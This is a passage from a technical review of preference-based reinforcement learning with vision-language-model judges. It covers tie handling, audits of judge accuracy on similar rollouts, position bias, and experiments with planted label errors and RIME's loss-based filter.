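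Robotics researchers met a more extreme version of this problem with human judges. A rule called volume removal prefers questions whose answers the robot considers equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that comparing a trajectory with itself is optimal under this rule, unless the person may answer "About Equal". Its predecessor, *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), chose questions by information gain instead. Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the true reward. For two identical trajectories, the answer is a coin flip under every possible reward, so the gain is zero. Users found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal in all the environments tested.

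However, an estimate of information gain is only as accurate as its model of the judge. A Bradley-Terry model assumes that a large difference in reward is easy to see, so it can rate a comparison as useful even when the gripper hides a fully open drawer. Wu and colleagues therefore also predict whether the VLM will answer.

### What happens to discarded abstentions

The information bound treats an abstention as carrying no information. An abstention doesn't indicate which segment is better, but it is decent evidence that the two are close. In Wu and colleagues' averages, judges abstained 2.7 times as often on the closest frames as on the most distant ones. RL-VLM-F discards this evidence. A label of (½, ½) would push the difference $d$ by $½-\sigma(d)$, always towards zero. Without that push, an accidental difference in reward between two equally useless states can persist, and the policy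 may pursue the higher reward.

Dropping ties can also distort the differences that remain. In a model by Rao and Kupper from 1967, a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference clears a threshold. With a threshold parameter $\theta \ge 1$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+\theta}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}$$

and the rest are ties. Take $\theta=3$, so that half of all exactly equal pairs are ties, and a true difference of 1. The judge picks A 47.5% of the time and B 10.9% of the time. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these answers alone gives log(47.5/10.9), or 1.47, which exaggerates the difference by almost half.

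Forcing the judge to choose has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that a rater who sees a tie picks at random, and show that the fitted difference becomes

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

In the same example, this is 0.77. Labels of (½, ½) produce the same value because, on average, they affect the fit exactly as coin flips do. All three treatments get the order right, but only a fit that gives ties their own probability, as Liu and colleagues propose, recovers the true difference of 1.

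Whether dropping ties biases the results depends on how the ties arise. In Davidson's 1970 model, the odds between A and B among comparisons that don't end in a tie still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so dropping ties wastes data but causes no bias. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this does not hold for Rao and Kupper's model. A dedicated tie model is also not always better in practice. When *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) ranked learning algorithms, Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than simple rules such as ignoring ties or splitting them.

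In RL-VLM-F, the VLM answers −1 both when it sees no difference and when it is unsure. If it can't tell an open drawer from a closed one because the gripper is in the way, treating the −1 as a tie teaches the reward model that open and closed are equally good, so discarding the answer is safer. If both drawers are plainly closed, the tie is correct and worth keeping. A prompt with separate answers for the two cases would make it possible to train on the ties and discard the unsure answers, provided the VLM can tell the cases apart.

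### The circle at the start of training

A useful comparison needs two segments that differ in progress, and an agent makes progress only once it has a useful reward. Wu and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox.

If a fraction $q$ of the stored images shows an open drawer, a random pair contains one open and one closed drawer with probability $2q(1-q)$. At $q=0.05$, a session of 40 queries includes about four such pairs. At $q=0.001$, it includes 0.08 on average, or one pair every 50,000 steps on RL-VLM-F's schedule. The learned reward then barely depends on whether the drawer is open, so training does not push the policy to open it more often, and $q$ stays low. If the policy does start opening the drawer more often, more pairs produce useful labels, which improve the reward and raise $q$ further.

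The other pairs can do harm. Suppose the judge guesses instead of abstaining, and the images in each pair differ mainly in the height of the gripper. Forty pushes of ½ in random directions typically leave a net push of about 3 towards a higher or a lower gripper, while the rare useful pairs contribute 0.04 per session towards an open drawer. The agent then learns to raise or lower its arm for no reason. This might help if the arm happens to bump into the handle, but the labels don't steer it there.

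The argument that errors on near-ties do little harm is weakest when the agent is still untrained. Misranking two states of almost equal value matters little when better states are available, but an untrained agent has only small improvements to choose from. A gripper 10 cm from the handle is barely better than one at 15 cm, and the agent has to learn that difference before it can reach the handle at all. If all the recordings are similar, selecting pairs more carefully cannot add variety. It has to come from outside the loop, for example from exploration, a rough hand-written reward or a starting position next to the object.

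How much this matters for a particular VLM depends on its accuracy and abstention rate at each degree of similarity, and on whether its errors on similar pairs are random or biased in one direction. The judge's answers alone are not enough to measure these. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, the same choice probabilities fit many combinations of reward, attention and default tendencies, so when a judge splits 60/40 on a pair, the two rollouts may be nearly equal in quality or just badly lit. Distinguishing these cases requires pairs whose correct order is known from another source, such as the simulator's reward or the position of frames in a successful rollout.

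## Label audits: how accuracy falls as rollouts become alike

A label audit tests a judge without training an agent. Researchers show the judge pairs of recordings whose correct order they already know, and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If they also group the pairs by similarity, they can calculate the judge's accuracy and abstention rate at each level of similarity and use both numbers in the information bound.

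Almost every audit defines similarity differently. Two recordings can count as similar because they are equally close to the goal, look alike, or are close together in time. Progress, appearance and time all change together while a drawer slides open, but when an untrained arm waves above a closed drawer, the images change without any change in progress.

### Ten bins of task progress

Wang and colleagues audited RL-VLM-F's judges on the training tasks. They measured task progress in each image, which for the drawer task is the distance the drawer has moved, and sorted the image pairs into ten bins by their difference in progress. They took the correct labels from the benchmark's reward function.

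On every task, the share of correct labels generally rose with the difference in progress, while the shares of wrong labels and abstentions fell. The trend was clearest for the cart and pole, the drawer and the soccer ball. Wang and colleagues present the results as bar charts and describe only the trends in the text.

The chart cannot show much about the start of training. If the ten bins are equally wide, the lowest one holds all pairs of images that are identical or differ by up to a tenth of the whole task. Nearly all of an untrained agent's pairs would fall into that bin.

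The ground-truth labels are also doubtful there. If Wang and colleagues also used images with a transparent arm for the audit, two closed drawers look identical, but the reward function still ranks them by the position of the invisible gripper. The sensible answer is to abstain, and a judge that picks one will be wrong half the time, no matter how well it interprets images.

### Frames from one demonstration

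SPEAR (Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives more detailed figures. Wu and colleagues took pairs of frames from a single demonstration, varied the number of frames between them, and averaged the answers of five open models from 2025: two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and the larger InternVL3-78B. The prompt for the published figures asked for conservative answers. The table below gives the abstention rates and accuracies for opening a drawer. Its last column applies the information bound from the theory section, $(1-a)(1-H(p))$, to each row.

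| Frames apart | Abstention | Accuracy of the labels given | Bits per query, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 0.014 |
| 6–10 | 61.6% | 79.6% | 0.10 |
| 11–20 | 49.2% | 91.3% | 0.29 |
| 21–30 | 29.5% | 100% | 0.71 |
| More than 30 | 11.6% | 99.4% | 0.84 |

A hundred queries about the closest frames produce 39 labels, 15 of them wrong. A hundred queries about the most distant frames produce 88 labels, and only about one query in 200 produces a wrong label.

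Abstention is a poor indicator of errors. In the first two rows, the models abstain equally often whether the frames are one to five apart or six to ten apart, but accuracy is 18 percentage points lower for the closer frames, where the labels are wrong almost twice as often. A training system that accepts every label its judge gives would take in all of these errors.

Wu and colleagues ran this test to check whether VLMs are confidently wrong when they don't abstain. They concluded from an average accuracy of 92.3% that the labels are reliably accurate in their set-up, but any such average depends on the mix of pairs. The plain average of the five rows, over all tasks, is 88.5%. Weighting each row by the share of queries answered raises it to 92.7%, because the judges answer more often when the frames are far apart. If an agent's recordings are all like those in the first row, the relevant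 accuracy is 61.5%.

The rows also average over different tasks. The first three cover opening a drawer, closing a door, soccer and pressing a button. Soccer has no figures beyond 20 frames and door closing has none beyond 30, presumably because those demonstrations are short. Door closing has the highest abstention rate in every row where it appears, so its absence lowers the average in the last row. Average abstention falls from 75.9% to 28.3%, but on the two tasks that appear in every row it falls from 68.9% to 28.3%. About a seventh of the drop in the averages therefore comes from the change of tasks. Accuracy on those two tasks rises from 58.7% to 99.7%, slightly more than the averages suggest.

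Drawer opening is one of the easier cases. On the closest frames, accuracy was 56.0% for the button task and 53.7% for soccer, and the bound for the button task is 0.002 bits per query. Accuracy was higher for door closing, at 75.0%, but the models abstained on 88.8% of those queries. Wu and colleagues do not say how many pairs they used, so the 75.0% may rest on very few answers.

The five-model average could also hide one much better judge. If one model were right 80% of the time on the closest frames and the other four 56.6%, the average would still be 61.3%. Each answer from the best model would carry 0.28 bits of information, compared with 0.037 for a judge with the average accuracy. A system with one well-chosen judge could therefore learn much more from close pairs than the table suggests. The strongest models of late 2026 may also do better than these five.

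### Recordings of agents that are still learning

Pairs drawn from a demonstration are unusually clean. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) instead measured accuracy on videos that a learning agent had produced. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk with its body level and 45 cm above the ground. The judge, GPT-5, received frames from a reference video with the right posture and from two candidate videos, and had to choose the candidate closer to the reference.

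When both candidates came from one policy, as is usual in preference-based reinforcement learning, 46.9% of the queries produced no usable preference, and 61.9% of the labels GPT-5 gave were correct. When the candidates came from policies trained separately, and selected to be easy to tell apart, 23.6% of the queries produced no usable preference and 84.7% of the labels were correct. By the information bound, a query provided at most 0.02 bits in the first case and 0.29 bits in the second.

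Accuracy on single-policy pairs is close to what Wu and colleagues found for frames one to five apart. The robots, judges and tasks all differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The single-policy accuracy also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points over five runs. Still, the result shows that labels on an agent's own rollouts can be almost as inaccurate as those Wu and colleagues measured, even with a stronger judge.

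The abstention rate is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the prompt. Kadokawa and colleagues report that VLMs rarely choose "can't decide" on their own. They therefore instructed GPT-5 to estimate the robot's height and tilt in each frame, apply Welch's t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages), and abstain if neither differed significantly. With only three frames per video, the test will miss many small but real differences, so some of the 46.9% comes from the instructions. SPEAR's conservative prompt likewise accounts for some of its abstentions. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the prompts are similar.

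### Differences in looks and differences in movement

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, examined which kinds of difference between rollouts help a VLM judge and which help a text-only language model. For 200 pairs of rollouts from Meta-World's button-pressing task, they compared each model's labels with reference labels from human experts. The VLM saw selected frames, while the language model read each rollout as lists of positions and actions.

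They measured visual difference by passing the frames through CLIP and computing the distance between the two resulting sets of vectors. For movement, they first gave each rollout $\sigma$ a volatility score:

$$\text{Vol}(\sigma) = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\lVert x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ combines the state and the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. An arm moving steadily in a straight line scores close to zero, and a jerky one scores high. The difference in movement between two rollouts is the gap between their scores.

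Wang, Zhao and colleagues sorted the pairs into 20 groups by visual difference, and again by difference in movement. The VLM's accuracy generally rose with visual difference, and the text model's generally rose with difference in movement. An average group has ten pairs, so one answer shifts its accuracy by ten percentage points, and only the overall trend is informative. They did not plot the VLM's accuracy against difference in movement or the text model's against visual difference, so both judges may simply find any large difference easier.

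Their examples from a door-opening task are better evidence that the two models have different weaknesses. In one pair, neither robot opened the door, and the final images looked alike. The VLM could not choose between them, while the text model detected from the position data that one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, one gripper had gripped the hinge side instead of the handle. The VLM detected this, but the text model rated the two attempts as equal. In a third, the text model judged that both robots had succeeded when only one door was open. Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often.

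### People find close pairs hard too

Kadokawa and colleagues also tested five people on their walking robot. Each participant saw the same 105 pairs of videos below a reference video, and could answer "left is better", "right is better" or "can't decide". Only body height and tilt counted. In this task, the distance of a robot from the target posture works out as

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{|h-45|}{40} + \frac{|\theta|}{20}\right)$$

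where $h$ is the body height in centimetres and $\theta$ the tilt in degrees. The distinguishability of a pair is the difference between the two robots' values of $d$.

For the least distinguishable pairs, participants chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. All five could decide on every pair only when the difference exceeded 0.4. With a difference that large, one robot could have perfect posture while the other stood 16 cm too tall and leaned by just over 3 degrees. When participants chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right when the difference exceeded 0.3.

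The 60% abstention rate is almost the same as the VLMs' rate on the closest drawer frames. But a person who abstains on 60% of queries and whose answers are right 80% of the time still provides 0.11 bits per query, about eight times as much as the VLMs did. The comparison is rough, because centimetres of body height can't be converted into frames of a drawer video, but it suggests that people are better at knowing when to abstain.

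Some of the participants' indecision had causes other than eyesight. A robot 8 cm too tall and one 8 cm too short have the same value of $d$, so they count as indistinguishable by this measure, even though their heights differ by 16 cm. Someone who sees the difference may still answer "can't decide" because both postures seem equally bad.

People who score behaviour while it happens are less consistent. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recorded ratings from 50 people, who scored agents continuously from −1 to 1 as the agents played three visual games. They turned each three-frame clip into a vector with an image encoder and plotted the vectors on a two-dimensional map. Clips that lay close together often had very different ratings, especially in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for trying things out at first, but later expect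 it to make progress.

The map is weak evidence because reducing vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances between them, and because two clips that look alike may deserve different ratings depending on what happened before them. Rising expectations also cannot explain inconsistent ratings from a VLM that receives each query separately. It has no memory of earlier queries, so its inconsistency has other causes.

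### Detail that may never reach the judge

A VLM's image encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The language model compares images using these vectors rather than the pixels themselves. Suppose an image is 300 pixels wide and shows 1.5 metres of table. If a drawer moves by a centimetre, its edge moves by two pixels, while a patch is often 14 pixels wide. If the encoder gives both images nearly the same vectors, the language model cannot recover the difference by reasoning.

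Wu and colleagues say that VLMs capture overall meaning well but may struggle with small spatial differences, such as a slightly open gripper. They did not test this directly, and their closest evidence is a small network that predicts from the encoder's output whether the judge will answer. Always predicting a 50% chance would give a mean squared error of 0.25. Comparing one summary vector per image reduced the error to 0.154, comparing the patches gave 0.166, and using both gave 0.151. Similarity in the encoder's output therefore helps predict abstention, but the finer detail in the patches adds little. Because every input to this network comes from the encoder, the result cannot show what the encoder leaves out.

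Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) test the effect of image detail more directly in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*. They drew several possible robot paths as trails of coloured dots on pictures of simulated homes, and asked which path fitted an instruction such as staying away from the window. When they shrank the pictures to limit each query to between 200 and 800 tokens, accuracy fell roughly in line with the number of tokens. (An image token is one of the vectors that the language model receives.) At least some of the errors therefore come from a lack of detail, and larger images or crops around the object should help.

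But the encoder can't be responsible for everything. Wu, Zhang and Brandão fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 98 examples, and its accuracy on questions about distance from objects rose by more than 20 points. If the encoder had lost the positions of the paths, retraining the language model could not have recovered them. However, fine-tuning can change the encoder as well, and the test included only 14 questions of this type, so a gain of 20 points is about three questions.

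### Motion and missing frames

RL-VLM-F and SPEAR's test both compared single images, so neither can show how well a VLM judges movement. Judges that see video usually get a small sample of its frames. In Kadokawa and colleagues' study, GPT-5 saw three frames, spaced one second apart, from each 90-frame video. That may be enough to judge posture, which is all they tested the VLM on, but a robot whose legs complete a cycle in 0.2 seconds takes five strides between frames, so its legs are in the same position in every frame.

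Better frame selection does not completely solve the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues selected frames where the robot paused or abruptly changed direction, which gave 10 to 20 frames per rollout in Meta-World. In one of their door-opening examples, both robots succeeded, but one briefly hesitated and drifted backwards. The similar-looking frames misled the VLM, while the text model detected the drift from the positions.

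Showing more frames can make paths harder to judge. When Wu, Zhang and Brandão presented each path as a row of screenshots of the moving robot, accuracy was only slightly better than chance. When all the paths were dotted lines in one picture, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right path 71.4% of the time in navigation tasks. They attributed the lower accuracy with screenshots to the small size of the images. But the VLM also had to piece each path together from successive positions, whereas the dotted lines showed the whole path, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Even with dotted lines, VLMs often failed to recognise the shortest or longest path.

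Newer models still seem to have trouble with motion. In *RoboWorM*, Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated robot videos that contain physical errors, such as an arm that changes length. They built a metric that estimates the robot's joint positions and checks whether its links stay rigid and its movements stay smooth. The metric's agreement with human annotations was 25.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest VLMs they tried. However, they used human labels to set its threshold for each type of robot, which helped it match the annotations. Detecting physically impossible motion is also a different task from ranking two physically possible rollouts.

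*VERTIGO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when VLMs rated camera movements. Shots that looked alike but moved differently got similar scores. The paper reports no figures for this, and scores given separately often cluster anyway, as the drawer scores in RL-VLM-F did.

### Image order and details in the wrong place

A judge can also see a difference and still give the wrong label. With RL-VLM-F's prompt, Wu and colleagues saw the judge favor the second image and mix up details, but they give no figures for either fault. Even so, a simple model shows why favoring one position matters most when the images are alike.

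Suppose a judge is biased towards the second image, so that the log odds of picking it equal the evidence in its favour plus 0.8. On a clear pair, where the evidence favours the better image by 3, the judge is right 98% of the time when that image comes second and 90% when it comes first. On a close pair, where the evidence favours the better image by only 0.2, the figures are 73% and 35%. If the order is random, average accuracy is 94% on the clear pair and 54% on the close one, compared with 95% and 55% without the bias. The bias therefore barely lowers average accuracy, even though the order of the images decides many of the answers on close pairs.

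An audit can expose the bias by asking about each pair twice, with the images swapped. Take a set of close pairs on which a judge is right half the time:

- If it guesses at random, it picks the same image both times in about 50% of pairs.
- If it always picks the second position, it never picks the same image twice.
- If it always picks the smoother arm movement, it picks the same segment every time.

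These judges have the same accuracy, but the last one's consistent errors would damage a reward model most. Wang, Zhao and colleagues query their judges several times, showing the rollouts in random order, and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. This detects a preference for one position, but it would assign full confidence to the judge that favors smooth arm movements.

The order of the images could also affect SPEAR's figures. Wu and colleagues do not say how they ordered the frames, but if the later frame of the demonstration always came second, a judge that favoured the second image would appear to recognise progress. Accuracy on the closest drawer frames was only 11 points above chance, so a slight bias could explain the whole advantage.

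VLMs may mix up details because they usually receive both images as one long sequence of vectors, so nothing prevents them from attaching a feature of one image to their description of the other. This is easier when the images are nearly identical, since almost everything in one also fits the other. Wu and colleagues changed their prompt so that the VLM analyses each segment by itself before comparing them. They report that this markedly reduced both problems and let agents learn tasks on which the original prompt had failed.

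However, VLMs in Wu, Zhang and Brandão's experiment did worse when they rated each path in its own picture than when they saw all the paths together, probably because the ratings did not follow a common standard. SPEAR compares the separate analyses at the end, which should reduce that problem. But if the VLM describes both images as "a slightly open drawer", it has no difference to judge by and will abstain. Wu and colleagues maintain that their prompt only reveals uncertainty that was already there. To settle this, they would have to show the VLM the same frames with both prompts and compare the abstention rates.

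### How far the audits apply to an untrained agent

The audits differ in where their pairs come from and in what they count as the right answer.

| Audit | Pairs | Measure of similarity | Reference ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RL-VLM-F | Single images | Difference in task progress | Simulator's reward |
| Wu and colleagues, SPEAR | Frames from one demonstration | Number of frames between them | Order in time |
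| Kadokawa and colleagues, GPT-5 | Videos of learning agents | One policy or separate policies | Distance from target posture |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, people | Videos of trained robots | Difference in distance from target | Distance from target posture |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues, PRIMT | Rollouts of one task | CLIP vectors or volatility | Human experts |

None of these reference orderings is ground truth for the stated goal. Hand-written rewards give credit for things that aren't in the prompt's goal sentence, such as grasping the cube in the sweeping task. Ordering frames by time has the same problem. Early in a drawer demonstration, the gripper approaches the handle while the drawer stays shut, so the later frame ranks higher. A VLM that takes "open the drawer" literally will see a closed drawer in both frames and reasonably abstain. Some of the abstentions on close frames may therefore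 reflect a vague goal more than poor vision.

Demonstrations are also easier to judge than an untrained agent's rollouts. Almost everything that changes in a successful demonstration changes because the robot is getting closer to the goal, so visible differences are useful clues. An untrained agent produces many pairs that look different but show equal progress, such as when the drawer is closed in both but the gripper is in opposite corners. None of the audits reports results for such pairs separately.

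In Wu and colleagues' RL-VLM-F run on the drawer task, the judge abstained 55.5% of the time, a rate between those for demonstration frames 6–10 and 11–20 apart. If abstention and accuracy were linked in the same way for a learning agent, 80% to 91% of the judge's labels would be correct. But on the walking robot, GPT-5 abstained less often, at 46.9%, and only 61.9% of its labels were correct. The labels from the drawer run would be easy to check because the simulator can rank every labelled pair, but Wu and colleagues report only how often the judge answered.

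## Experiments with planted errors: what wrong labels do to learning

An audit can show that 38% of a judge's labels are wrong, but not how much worse an agent trained on those labels will be. To measure this, researchers have a scripted teacher label the pairs correctly, change some of the labels on purpose, and train an agent on the resulting labels. This lets them vary the errors while keeping the task and the learning algorithm the same. The method's weakness is that planted errors may be quite unlike the errors a VLM makes.

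### Scripted teachers with one fault each

*B-Pref* started this line of work in 2021. Its scripted teacher is perfect by default, and each variant has a single fault.

| Teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Flips 10% of the labels at random |
| Stoc | Picks the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it errs mostly on pairs with similar total rewards |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |
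| Equal | Answers "equally good" when the total rewards are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both segments have a low total reward |

The experiments covered two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE learned fairly well from the Equal and Skip teachers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than perfect labels.

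The Skip teacher is the closest of these to a VLM that abstains when neither rollout achieves anything. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison over five runs. On the four-legged task, where the maximum return is 1,000, PEBBLE averaged 620 with perfect labels, 743 with the Equal teacher and 776 with the Skip teacher. On Meta-World's hammer task, the success rates were 37%, 53% and 55%. The results vary so much between runs that the gains may be due to chance, but neither kind of abstention seems to have lowered the agents' performance.

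The gain from some wrong labels could also plausibly be real, because a perfect teacher labels a near-tie as consistently as an obvious pair. With an error rate of zero, the fitted reward difference between the two segments has no finite optimum, so training keeps pushing apart two rewards that should be almost equal.

A method that works with a scripted teacher may not work with a real judge. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that some methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones, even on easy walking tasks, and warned that tests with scripted labels can mislead.

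### How a filter looks for wrong labels

If randomly flipping 10% of the labels can do serious damage, an obvious remedy is to find the flipped labels and remove them. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on top of PEBBLE, relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A label to which the reward model still assigns a very low probability is therefore suspect.

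The measure of surprise is the loss, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the judge's choice. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

RIME uses this value as its threshold, with $\rho$ set to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. Because the agent's behaviour keeps changing, and new behaviour also raises the model's loss, RIME adds a tolerance that shrinks over time. It trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold, reverses those to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%, and leaves out the rest.

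With $\rho = 0.1$, and ignoring the tolerance, the threshold is 2.35, so RIME drops any label that the reward model gives a probability below about 9.5%. If the model gives A a 95% chance of being better, a vote for B has a loss of 3.0 and RIME drops it. If the model gives A only a 55% chance, a vote for B has a loss of 0.8 and stays. The filter can therefore only catch errors on pairs where the reward model is already confident.

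The filter works well against randomly flipped labels. Cheng and colleagues averaged results over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs for each. Compared with PEBBLE, the filter raised the success rate from 50% to 86% on pressing a button, from 19% to 52% on sweeping and from 26% to 42% on hammering. It roughly doubled the average return on the four-legged task, from 209 to 416, but did not improve it on Cheetah, a running task (605 with PEBBLE and 602 with the filter).

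Even with filtering, RIME needed more labels when more of them were wrong. On the button task with 10,000 labels, its success rate fell from 99.9% with 10% of labels wrong to 92% with 20% wrong and 39% with 30% wrong. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate raised it to 80%.

Simpler methods also helped. On the button task with 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time. Dropping a growing share of the highest-loss labels raised this to 74%, and an absolute-error loss, which Luu and colleagues also used with VLM ratings, raised it to 71%. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, raised it only to 28%, and *B-Pref* had also found it ineffective.

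### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips are the easiest kind of error for RIME, because many of them fall on clear pairs. A VLM's errors are more common on similar pairs. Li and colleagues therefore planted errors in several patterns, at overall rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and trained agents with RIME. The patterns concentrate errors on pairs with one of these properties:

- **Similar rollouts.** The states and actions in the two rollouts are close together.
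- **Similar encodings.** A neural network compresses each rollout into a short vector, and the two vectors are close.
- **Different torques.** One robot uses much larger joint torques than the other.
- **Uncertain reward model.** The reward model currently predicts almost equal totals.
- **Similar and uncertain.** A score that combines the first and fourth properties is high.

The table shows the average final return over five runs, in order of error rate (10 / 20 / 30 / 40%).

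| Errors fall on | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair (uniform) | 848 / 633 / 363 / 120 | 652 / 555 / 473 / 309 | 575 / 328 / 313 / 102 |
| Similar rollouts | 777 / 658 / 517 / 360 | 585 / 568 / 381 / 270 | 443 / 278 / 214 / 89 |
| Similar encodings | 884 / 814 / 663 / 94 | 601 / 532 / 369 / 212 | 402 / 317 / 230 / 130 |
| Different torques | 905 / 723 / 625 / 271 | 642 / 594 / 440 / 114 | 568 / 419 / 216 / 107 |
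| Uncertain reward model | 918 / 674 / 498 / 113 | 550 / 455 / 182 / 2 | 460 / 340 / 195 / 120 |
| Similar and uncertain | 762 / 660 / 369 / 170 | 562 / 508 / 295 / 0 | 326 / 231 / 156 / 91 |

Standard deviations between 100 and 200 are common here, so many of the differences mean little, but some are too large to dismiss. On Cheetah, with 40% of labels wrong, agents still reached 309 when the flips were random, but learned nothing when the errors fell on pairs where the reward model was uncertain. The pattern was similar on Meta-World's button task. With 30% of labels wrong, the average return was 2,782 with random flips, 1,306 with errors on similar rollouts and 865 with errors on uncertain pairs. Errors tied to the size of the gripper's movements did less harm than random ones, with an average return of 3,477.

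Li and colleagues report that at a 10% error rate, patterned errors led to lower returns than random flips in 83% of comparisons on the three walking and running tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all eight patterns for a task are compared with the same five runs with random flips. If those runs happen to go well, all eight patterns look harmful. For another pattern, which combines torque with uncertainty, they tried several mixing weights and reported the most effective one for each task and error rate, which exaggerates the pattern's effect.

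The "uncertain" pattern is also harsher than confusion, because the teacher is wrong about every affected pair, not just half of them.

### Does the filter make things worse?

Li and colleagues conclude that learners without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. They report that, compared with PEBBLE and two methods derived from it, RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Coming first among four methods is a demanding standard, since each would fail to do so 75% of the time if all four were equally good.

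The filter looks better in a direct comparison with PEBBLE, using their tables of final returns. Seven patterns at four error rates give 28 comparisons per task. PEBBLE had the higher average in 18 of them on Cheetah, 8 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. On the three Meta-World tasks, with four patterns in common, it was ahead in 9 of 48. So the filter usually helped, and its failures were concentrated on Cheetah, where Cheng and colleagues had found no benefit even with random flips.

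RIME's worst results follow from how its filter works. When the reward model predicts nearly equal totals, right and wrong labels both have a loss of about 0.7, so the planted errors stay in the training set. The filter may also drop correct labels that contradict a confident but mistaken prediction. Training on the remaining labels reinforces the reward model's mistakes, and its new predictions determine which labels the filter drops next. PEBBLE keeps all the correct labels. With errors on uncertain pairs, its Cheetah agents scored 322 at a 30% error rate and 188 at 40%, compared with 182 and 2 for RIME. SURF, a PEBBLE descendant that uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, has a similar feedback problem and was often the worst of the four methods.

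The same tables help test whether errors on similar rollouts do little harm, as the theory of near-ties suggests. For PEBBLE this mostly holds, since these errors led to lower returns than random flips in only 9 of 24 comparisons across the six tasks. For RIME they led to lower returns in 18 of 24. RIME's filter can remove the more harmful random flips on clear pairs, but it lets through most of the less harmful errors on similar rollouts. These counts only compare averages, many of them close together, but they fit both the theory and the way the filter works.

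A designer who knows where the errors fall has a more direct remedy. On Walker, Li and colleagues removed the labels on the most similar pairs of rollouts or gave them less weight. Removing a share that matched the true error rate consistently beat RIME alone. At error rates of 30% and 40%, training on only the more distinct half of the pairs also beat it. Nobody knows a VLM's error rate in advance, but a program can measure the similarity of two rollouts without knowing which one is better.

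### Filtering with an untrained reward model

RIME filters labels using the reward model's predictions, which are worthless at the start of training. If an untrained model predicts 50/50 for every pair, every label has a loss of 0.693, whether it is right or wrong. With the constants that Cheng and colleagues chose, the threshold is 0.713, so the filter keeps every label. A real network with random initial weights is worse, because its predictions differ from 50/50 at random and the filter favours labels that happen to agree with them.

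To give the filter a better start, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward during PEBBLE's exploration phase. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start and tested it separately from the filter, with five runs per setting. Results are returns for Walker and success rates for the button task.

| Method | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
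|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker, the filter did not clearly help without the warm start, and at 10% errors it may have done harm. On the button task it helped even without the warm start, probably because there were more labels. Walker had 500 or 1,000 in total, while the button task had 10,000 or 20,000, so the period before the reward model had learned anything useful was a much smaller part of its training. VLM judges usually label thousands of pairs, which is encouraging. However, the errors in these experiments were random flips of labels from a teacher that could tell every pair apart, and a VLM's first few thousand labels may contain very little information.

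The warm start also trains the reward model to reward novelty rather than progress on the task. For a walking robot the two overlap, since a robot that moves reaches new states. But when the task is to open a drawer, a model trained on novelty gives high rewards to unusual arm positions even if the drawer stays closed, and the filter would begin by accepting labels that agree with those rewards.

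Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, start the reward model with reliable labels instead. Their system, ROVED, combines LIV, an image-text similarity model, with a more expensive judge, which can be a person or a VLM. LIV scores every frame of two 50-step segments against the goal sentence, and the segment with the higher total is labeled as preferred.

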